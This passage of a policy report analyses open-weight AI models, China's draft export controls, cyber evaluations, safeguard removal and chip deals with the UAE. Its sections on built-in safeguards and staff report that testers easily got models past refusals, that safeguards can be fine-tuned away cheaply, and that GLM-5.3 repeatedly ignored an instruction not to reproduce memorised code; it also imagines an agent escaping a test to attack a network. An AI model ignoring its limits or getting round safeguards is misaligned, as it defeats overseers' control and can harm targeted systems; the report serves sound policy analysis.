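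*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, August 2026) went further, describing American AI companies as keeping "even their trailing models closed". That is accurate for the flagship models of the leading American companies but a little too sweeping overall, because OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Google and Nvidia publish smaller models too. A few executives decided to keep models closed, without an order from the American government, and they or their successors could reverse the decision.

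### China's draft catalogue of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control catalogue (商务部, 2026). China has had such a catalogue since 2001. In CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, one part lists technologies that nobody may export. A much longer part lists technologies whose export the government restricts, usually by requiring a licence.

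The next table sorts the main AI provisions by what an exporter would have to do. It draws on the ministry's answers to reporters, in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), and on two news reports, PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

| Treatment | What it would apply to |
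|---|---|
| Banned | AI that generates and mutates malicious code; core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data; agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work |
| Licence needed | Models with two trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading capabilities; AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |
| Automatic licence | Open-source releases; installing a restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad; joint research that uses foreign resources |
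| No control | Technology already public; use of a model through an API, website or app; light versions that run on the user's own device |

A model's parameters are essentially its weights. The draft does not name any models, but Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have over two trillion parameters, according to PBS News. A size limit is easy for developers to understand and officials to check, but size is a poor measure of danger. Better training methods let smaller models do what once took larger ones, and a company could avoid the rule by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. The second criterion, world-leading capabilities, could cover such a model, but only if officials can agree on how to test for them.

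A more important uncertainty is how the cyber entries apply to general models. A good general model can find vulnerabilities and write malicious code because it is good at programming. If the ban on malicious-code technology covered every model with this ability, it would end open releases of China's best models. The ministry evidently does not intend that, since it grants open-source releases an automatic licence, so the ban is probably aimed at specialised tools. In its answers, the ministry does not say at what point the ban would cover a general model.

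The October draft would exempt access through APIs, so foreign customers could still use even restricted models over the internet. Whether to limit such access was an open question in the summer. In July, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, described talks between the commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about controls on both open and closed models. One proposal involved simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones. According to Reuters, carried in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the talks also covered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

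American rules do not restrict published weights, but the order of June 2026 treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. China's draft would do the opposite, controlling the movement of the model itself but not hosted use. The Chinese approach makes more sense as a way of keeping control, because a provider can cut off a hosted customer later. It is also good for business, since a foreign company that cannot easily get the weights may pay a Chinese provider for access.

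### Whether the draft reaches public downloads

财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft would not affect models that are already public, and that developers would need a licence to publish models on the restricted list in future but would receive it automatically. The ministry described the process as essentially "file and export", which would give it notice of a release but little reason to block one.

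Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. Until a final catalogue takes effect, only a temporary registration rule is binding. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any listed technology, including by licensing it for use abroad or transferring its ownership. Each company decides whether its technology is on the list, then reports what it is exporting, to whom, to which country and for what purpose. These requirements fit the sale of a factory process better than the publication of a file that anyone can download.

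Chinese developers nevertheless seem to treat publication as something they should register. On 22 October an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers some of its recent and forthcoming models, for both open release and licensing abroad. The founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses told 财联社 that smaller companies had been cautious because they had to guess what the rules allowed. A clear procedure could lead them to export more.

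Both companies had gone abroad before the announcement. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models.

Releases have continued. On 23 October, a week after the draft appeared, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) places in the three-trillion-parameter class, well above the proposed limit. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). This is weak evidence of government pressure, because Alibaba had withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max in 2025,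 long before the draft. It may simply want to sell access to its best models, as Meta does.

*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, a 2026 column in The Straits Times, concludes that Beijing is still letting companies publish model weights while making clear that it could stop them. That seems right. Once companies are used to filing for every large release, officials only have to stop granting the licence automatically. A government that has built its services on Chinese open models would keep its existing copies but might never get the next version.

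### Why Beijing allows open releases

Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries should encourage open source and sharing. Webster thinks the many observers who took this as a promise to keep publishing model weights read too much into one line. Xi next spoke about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better protection against loss of control. Chinese policy has long paired development with security, and Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two for open weights.

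The October draft fits that reading. According to 央视新闻, the ministry warns that malicious-code technology could be used against infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that non-state actors or malicious organisations might obtain it. The ministry also promises easier licensing for open source, help for developing countries, and extra support for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted. China can therefore use the same licensing system to reward friendly governments.

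According to Webster, open releases have benefited China by attracting foreign users who may later buy Chinese cloud services, drawing attention that helps start-ups find investors and staff, and putting pressure on American companies' prices. Publishing weights also suits companies that are short of chips, because users run the model on their own hardware.

Chinese officials could have stopped the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster infers that they did not consider the risk unacceptable. The inference is reasonable, but officials were still discussing possible controls in July and may not have been ready to act. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because the state already identifies and watches people who go online in China, and running the best models at full capacity costs millions of dollars. A model that threatened Chinese computer systems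 would be more likely to change the policy.

If he is right, Beijing will decide whether to restrict open models mostly by the danger they pose to China. An open model that helped Russia attack Ukrainian power stations, or helped a government in Africa spy on its opponents, would do China little direct harm. Other countries could therefore wait a long time for China to impose the controls they want. Cyberattacks by criminals give China and other countries a better reason to act together, because criminals who can download a Chinese model can also use it to attack Chinese companies.

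### What developers can remove before they publish

A developer has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. One is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns from it. Fine-tuning easily removes refusals because the model still has the knowledge, but someone who wants to restore missing knowledge has to find the material and train the model on it.

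Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks before the open release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also reported results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) includes those results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
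| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Anyone who wants the lost ability can download DeepSeek's model, which did better on the same test. Moonshot's restraint therefore hindered attackers very little, although it shows that a company under strong competitive pressure will give up some performance for safety.

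Filtering probably works less well for hacking than for most other dangers, because repairing software requires knowledge of how it breaks. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A developer cannot remove all the relevant knowledge without making the model worse at programming, the main thing customers pay for.

The results in biology are more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data that excluded documents related to biological threats. These models did much worse than models trained on unfiltered data on questions about such threats, and about as well on other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) from papers on the subject. The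 filtered models resisted this far better than models whose developers had added protections only after the main training.

Filtering also has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so a user with the right papers and a search tool could get around much of the protection. The models were also far smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model may be able to infer some of the missing information from the ordinary biology it has learned. A state weapons programme could use its own experts and documents to retrain the model or fill its prompts. Filtering should mainly hold back novices and small groups, who have the fewest other ways to get the information.

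Developers can also attack their own models before release. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then compared the result with other open and closed models. This is the right test because a hostile user will start by doing the same. It comes closer to measuring NTIA's marginal risk than a test of how often the unmodified model refuses harmful requests. But the result is valid only for the methods known at the time, and the weights will still be in circulation when someone invents a better one.

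No American or Chinese law requires this kind of test before publication. A law requiring it would not affect most releases and would be easier to defend in an American court than a general ban. If only one country adopted it, developers in the other could still publish untested models.

### Restraint by one country at a time

Meta's withdrawal is a rough test of what happens when a leading publisher in one source state holds back. Recipient states still had good open models, because Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu kept publishing better ones.

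Commey's rule that the rates of independent routes add up allows a rough estimate. Suppose a government cannot train a given model itself but can expect to get an equivalent from a Chinese developer after 5.5 months, from an American developer after two years, or by theft after four years. The first figure is the midpoint of AISI's range for open models on cyber tasks, and the other two are only illustrative.

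| Who stops publishing | Average wait for a substitute |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.1 months |
| American developers only | 4.9 months |
| Chinese developers only | 16 months |
| Both | 48 months |

In this example, American restraint adds less than a month, Chinese restraint adds about a year, and the two together add almost four years. The routes are not really independent, because Chinese developers learn from American models, and a strict American policy on hosted access might slow them too. Correcting for this should not change the order of the results as long as Chinese companies publish the best open models. If Meta or another American company regained the lead, the second and third rows would switch places.

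Each government also has a reason to wait for the other to stop publication first. If American companies stop publishing weights, foreign developers have one more reason to build on Chinese models such as Qwen or Kimi. If Chinese companies stop, American companies gain the influence that the US government seeks for them in its AI Action Plan. Both countries may prefer that nobody publish a model that can design a pathogen, but neither gains much by being the only one to hold back.

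An agreement on publishing weights would at least be easy to verify, because nobody can publish weights secretly, whereas inspectors might miss a secret training run or a warehouse full of chips. Within hours of a release, each side could download the other's model and test it. But detection would come too late to undo a breach, so the threat of some response would have to deter it. The two governments would also need a common test for dangerous capabilities. A threshold of two trillion parameters would be a bad choice, for the reasons above, and each side would suspect the other of choosing thresholds that suit its own companies.

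So far, the two countries have agreed on less than this. They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. In September 2026, according to AsiaOne, they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. PBS News describes the channel as a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. If, for example, an American AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese network, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating the incident as an act of war.

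Neither account mentions any commitment to delay a release, share test results before one or withhold weights above a certain level. If one government warned the other only after Moonshot or Meta had published a dangerous model, the other would have little time to protect its systems. The dialogue could take up release decisions later. As a modest first step, each government could tell the other in advance about open releases that its testers consider dangerous. China's new registration system could give its officials some of the information they would need, but American officials would still depend on what companies volunteer.

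## What published models already give other states

If the United States and China stopped publishing model weights, every other state would keep the models it has already downloaded. Their value to a government depends on how good the models are, what it takes to run them, and what the government has to add before it can use them against anyone.

### From Llama to Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture to Harvard students, lists 18 key open-weight releases since February 2023. Meta and the French company Mistral made six of the first seven. The other eleven begin with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and all but OpenAI's gpt-oss are Chinese.

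The latest models can also do much more. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did any economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which drew wide attention in January 2025, whereas Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that Anthropic earns its money from. The claim about R1 is exaggerated, but a government that downloaded GLM-5.3 got a model that can work on a problem for hours by itself, rather than the clever chatbot it would have got with R1.

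By early December 2026 the best open model was probably Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models take to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, Raschka put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

### Who has downloaded them, and where

Meta counted a billion downloads of Llama by March 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen overtook it later that year. Such totals are a poor measure of use, because automated systems download the same file repeatedly, while a ministry needs only one copy. They are also a poor guide to quality. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it in November 2025, but in its first month on the download site Hugging Face it got only a tenth as many downloads as R1 had, and under a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

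Nobody publishes reliable counts of downloads by country. The best national figures are for chatbots. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also lists Iran among the countries where adoption was strongest, but gives no percentage. Euronews (2026) adds Syria, Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Uganda to the countries where DeepSeek did well. Microsoft estimates that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions.

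These are shares of a market that is small in some of the countries. ClickOrlando (2026), an American local news site, reports that few people in Belarus or Cuba used AI at all, and that DeepSeek was often popular where it was the default chatbot on Huawei and other Chinese phones. But the market is growing. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the share of people using any AI product rose 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia between the first half of 2025 and early 2026.

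Most of this use probably goes through DeepSeek's own app and servers, so the company or the Chinese government could end it. Microsoft's estimates start from data its own products collect, and would not include an intelligence service running a model on an isolated network. They are good evidence that ordinary people turn to a Chinese supplier because of American access restrictions, but they provide almost none about which models those countries' governments run.

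It is easier to see people running the weights themselves, or paying someone else to, among American companies. The House Homeland Security Committee spent seven months studying companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. It found that Chinese open models are widely used across the economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day by Cloutier and colleagues' count, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

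The committee also found that much of this use is hard to trace, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from. If investigators who can demand documents from American companies have trouble tracing the models, foreign intelligence agencies will do no better at tracing those used by a Belarusian ministry.

The two House chairmen compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. The comparison fits a company that has built its products on Qwen and would need months to replace it. It fits a government that wants a model for hacking or surveillance less well, since Beijing cannot switch off a copy the government already has and can only withhold the next version.

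### How far behind on hacking

Testers have measured hacking better than any other dangerous ability. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two open models with older closed ones. The comparison starts with 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen suit someone with technical training who knows little about security, and eight would challenge an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

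GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The institute builds simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses, gives the model an initial foothold and measures how far it gets. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had never been at the frontier in hacking.

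Commey's model borrows its lag of four to seven months from these two results. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025. It trusts the network result less than the task result because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

The open models were also cheaper. A network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's attacks achieved less, so it is fairer to compare costs only on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. On those, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek cost $0.28.

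UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But the simulated networks have no defenders or alarms, which tends to make the results overestimate how well the models would do in real attacks.

### Kimi K3 in July, GLM-5.3 in August

Later in July the British institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, before Moonshot published the weights. The main test in their joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), was ExploitBench. It gives a model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the model tries to build a working attack from it. The test covers 41 flaws, and a model earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program up to running any code on the victim's machine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives exact scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4%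 for GLM-5.2, and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models.

Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the American models reached it on an average of 20. An attacker needs that last stage, so this gap matters more than the difference in overall scores. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the American leaders. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, which shows that it could sometimes take over a small, badly defended network if somebody got it inside first.

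The assessment was preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the two institutes could run only some of their usual tests, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The institutes also turned off the American models' external safeguards, which the public cannot do.

The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Kimi K3 would have learned to program well from those answers without learning to attack. This explanation fits the scores. If it is right, limits on hosted models kept a dangerous ability out of a published one, at least for a while.

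On 14 August Zhipu, also called Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3. The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice its predecessor's result, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). On CyberGym, another test of skill with software vulnerabilities, it scored 84.5%, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Axios's *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu considered the model capable enough to justify holding back the weights for two weeks of safety work.

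GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that all the gains came from further training, mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Zhipu therefore doubled the score in about two months without repeating the most expensive stage of development.

Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 is a large step. The House report took its comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which could also build complete attacks by itself, from an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

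The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular also reviewed a separate test in which the model had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code. Such a test can therefore overstate how well a model would do on a program it has never seen, such as a particular power station's control software. But that memory is just as useful to a real attacker targeting popular open-source software.

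The most realistic experiment concerns the time between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Anyone can read the fix for an open-source program and work out what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this for six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. It succeeded with all six, at about $1,000 of computing each and within 48 hours, producing a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The same approach failed against Chrome after they had spent around $100,000.

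### Lags in general ability

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, combines many hacking tests into one index and finds that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That is no better than the British result for GLM-5.2. The difference may come from the choice of tests, or from the leap in closed models' abilities in April 2026, which widened the gap open developers had to close.

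The lag in general ability is usually shorter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's average of about four months and calculates 4.4 months from data by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that models can complete. The table compares the estimates.

| Estimate | Ability | Open models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, internal tests | Hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
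| UK AISI, 70 tasks | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK AISI, simulated networks | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Mozilla, from Epoch AI | General | Average | About 4 |
| Mozilla, from METR data | Length of task | Average | 4.4 |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

Cloutier and colleagues warn against measuring several years of models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits a particular period. Once closed models get nearly everything right on an old test, an open model can appear to have caught up when it has only neared the test's maximum score. I would treat any single figure for the gap as accurate to within a couple of months. None of the figures supports the idea that recipient states are years behind or that they have caught up.

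### Biology

There is less evidence on biological weapons. UK AISI says its hacking results cannot be carried over to other fields, and no government has published a comparable figure for the lag in biology.

General science scores offer a rough guide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was among the models given extra safeguards against helping novices make such weapons. In CAISI's tests six months later, the open model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 83.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 78.8% for Opus 4. Answering exam questions is very different from guiding someone through laboratory work, and only some of the questions are about biology. But if Opus 4 was near the level of capability that worried Anthropic, open models have probably been near it since late 2025.

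Some evidence points the other way. In August 2025, a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had deliberately made as dangerous as possible still did worse in biology than o3, an older hosted model that OpenAI did not consider highly dangerous in this field. Several generations of open models have followed, and developers could learn a lot by repeating the test on GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### What the built-in safeguards stop

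Published models still have the refusals that their developers trained into them, but these have hardly hindered testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of the British institute's tasks, but the testers easily got it to do them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from building attacks. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios, and Ament and colleagues met no refusals during their work on Firefox.

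Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of its simulated tests, but never got past those of Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, and has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the independent testers' experience with GLM-5.3 is consistent with its findings.

In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI found that the model refuses some sensitive biological questions, though fewer than American models do. It also seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open models. Anyone running a copy can still remove the safeguards. The House chairmen estimate that this takes a few thousand dollars of computing, which any government could afford. Removing dangerous knowledge before release, as Moonshot partly did with K3.1 Pro, is the only protection here that lasts for any time after publication.

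### What it takes to run one

A chip can work quickly only with weights that are in its memory, so the size of a model's file sets the minimum number of chips needed to run it quickly. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes at four bits per weight and would take up twice that at eight. The next table gives the minimums for Nvidia's H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Weights | Size at 4 bits | H200s at 4 bits | H200s at 8 bits |
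|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 10 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | 700 billion | 350 GB | 3 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 203 GB | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 118 GB | 1 | 2 |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 | 1 |

A working system needs more than this, because the chips must also hold the text the model is processing for every user at once. This is the main reason Moonshot recommends 64 chips, far more than ten. If those were H200s, Kimi K3's weights at four bits would take up less than a sixth of their memory, and the rest could be used to serve many people.

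At $30,000 a chip, 64 chips cost about $1.9 million. GLM-5.3, which was better at hacking than Kimi K3, fits on one ordinary eight-chip server even with its weights stored at eight bits each, and those eight chips cost about $240,000. Almost any government and many criminal groups could afford that.

Running thousands of agents would take many more chips, and the British institute's network attacks give a way to estimate how many. Suppose that a chip rents for $2 an hour and that a model's advertised price just covers the chips. An attack with GLM-5.2 that costs $46 then uses 23 hours of one chip's time, so a thousand such attacks a day would need about 960 chips, and ten thousand would need about 9,600. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $1.19 an attack, a thousand a day would need about 25 chips, although the attacks would not get as far.

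The true numbers may be higher. The House Homeland Security Committee says leading Chinese developers sell at heavy losses with state support. If so, their prices do not cover the cost of the chips. The estimate is crude, but it fits the pattern that export limits restrict the scale of attacks more than they restrict a first attempt. On the same assumptions, each of the Firefox attacks used only about ten chips for two days.

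### When the frontier jumps

Four months sounds short, but what it means depends on how fast the frontier moves. METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every D months for closed models, and open models are L months behind, closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/D)

With Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, closed models could manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. When a closed model can manage a 12-hour task, its open rival would manage one of about seven hours. If the doubling time fell by half, the same lag would give a factor of three, so the gap in ability can grow even if the lag stays the same.

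Mozilla's figures currently show the opposite, with open models doubling every 3.9 months. At those rates, they would catch up with closed models in less than a year. I doubt they will, because open developers learn a lot from closed models and will probably slow down as they get close.

Progress is also uneven. In April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. In June the best open model was only four months behind on ordinary tasks, but those four months included the April jumps. A state that depended on downloadable models could not get one that reliably built complete attacks until GLM-5.3 came out at the end of August.

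That delay helped defenders, who used early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The next such jump in capability will help them much less if a developer can again reproduce it in a few months by training an existing base model further.

A lag also matters only to users who are competing with someone, so it matters more for hacking than for surveillance. A published model that sorts intercepted messages for a police force works just as well after a company in California develops a better one.

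### Staff, data and operational skill

Nathan Lambert, who follows open models in his newsletter Interconnects, doubts that the weights matter as much as the test scores suggest. Earlier in the autumn he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, since GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little had visibly changed. A wave of serious vulnerabilities and reported hacks followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely keeps to his view but says he is nervous about it and no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word.

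His best argument is that an attack needs several things to go right. To use the Firefox page, an attacker has to choose the right target, get him to visit it, keep the access without raising an alarm, and know which of the stolen files are worth reading. Ament and colleagues also spent more than $100,000 on preparation, partly to build a realistic place to practise, before they could run attacks for $1,000 each.

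Saxe takes the opposite view in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that most hacking groups are not limited by any single task, so a private agent that helps a little with all of them could change their work more than a brilliant exploit-writer would. He imagines a few people managing teams of agents that break into a network and spread through it with hardly any supervision.

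Lambert and Saxe are partly talking about different attackers. Lambert's missing steps are an obstacle for a newcomer. A state with an established hacking service already has people who do those steps every day, so a cheap, private model adds to its capabilities almost immediately. Saxe's argument applies best to the groups in between, which have some skill but too few people.

Some of the missing skill can also be downloaded. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a free Chinese tool for testing network security that ran on a DeepSeek model. Such a tool contains much of the routine knowledge that a beginner lacks, though the case doesn't show how much this attacker already knew.

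Agents also need supervision. When Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway to get the right answer. An agent that ignores its limits in a real operation could attack the wrong network or attract enough attention to expose the people running it. A careful intelligence service will want staff who can notice such behavior, which limits how many agents it can use at once.

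Data matters more than hacking skill for most other uses. To recognise an enemy's vehicles, a model needs labelled pictures of them, taken from the right height and in the right weather. Surveillance needs access to telephone networks, cameras and files on citizens, which governments can get more easily than anyone else because they can order companies to hand it over. A biological weapons programme needs laboratories and people who have done similar work, and a language model can replace only part of their experience.

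A state with engineers can also improve the model itself. Zhipu more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score through further training alone, and anyone may try the same with the weights of GLM-5.3. This would take chips, people with reinforcement learning experience, and a large collection of practice targets with a reliable way to tell whether each attack worked. Few recipient states have all of this today. But anyone who holds a published model keeps at least the capabilities it had at release, and those with good engineers can continue making it more dangerous after developers stop releasing new models.

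## Agreements with governments that want chips and models

A government that has downloaded a good open model may still want things it cannot download, such as tens of thousands of advanced chips, use of the best hosted models, and assurance that nobody will cut it off. A source state can offer these in exchange for promises, typically that the recipient will guard its data centres, screen the customers who rent its chips, and keep the chips from reaching third countries or forbidden users. If the recipient breaks these promises, the source state can stop future deliveries.

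In a 2024 article, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, sorted American opinion on AI exports into three strategies. Supporters of control want to keep the best technology among a few allies. Supporters of diffusion want to sell it widely before Chinese companies do. Supporters of leverage want to use sales to get concessions. According to *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), the diffusion rule of January 2025 was meant to serve all three aims. Since the rule was withdrawn, the US government has bargained with one country at a time.

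### Chips for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most developed agreement. Its main AI company, G42, used to work closely with Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Under American pressure, G42 promised to remove their equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under a security agreement backed by the American and UAE governments. In May 2025 the two governments reached a preliminary deal that would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return.

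The deal includes a planned five-gigawatt campus of data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski put the power needed for 100,000 current chips at 130 to 180 megawatts. At that rate, the finished campus could hold about three to four million chips. All recipient states together now have computing power equal to about three million H100s.

In July 2026 the US government removed the licence requirement for most of these imports. A rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of NATO members and other allies. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE government, G42, its sister company Core42 and American firms such as Microsoft and OpenAI no longer need licences for AI chips they use there. The UAE is the only country in the group that belongs to none of the international export control regimes.

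The exemption is narrower than some headlines suggested. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the rule widens the licensing exceptions but keeps the licence requirements. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes a separate approval system for individual companies. According to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), an exporter may use that system only if BIS has approved the buyer and every end user by name, and must still check for sanctions and forbidden uses. The usual licence requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent company also applies in the UAE, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

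Approving companies by name is a sensible way to enforce conditions, because BIS can remove one company from the list without cutting off the whole country. That threat is easier to carry out, and so more credible. But approval depends mainly on who receives the chips, and an approved company has a lot of freedom in what it runs on them.

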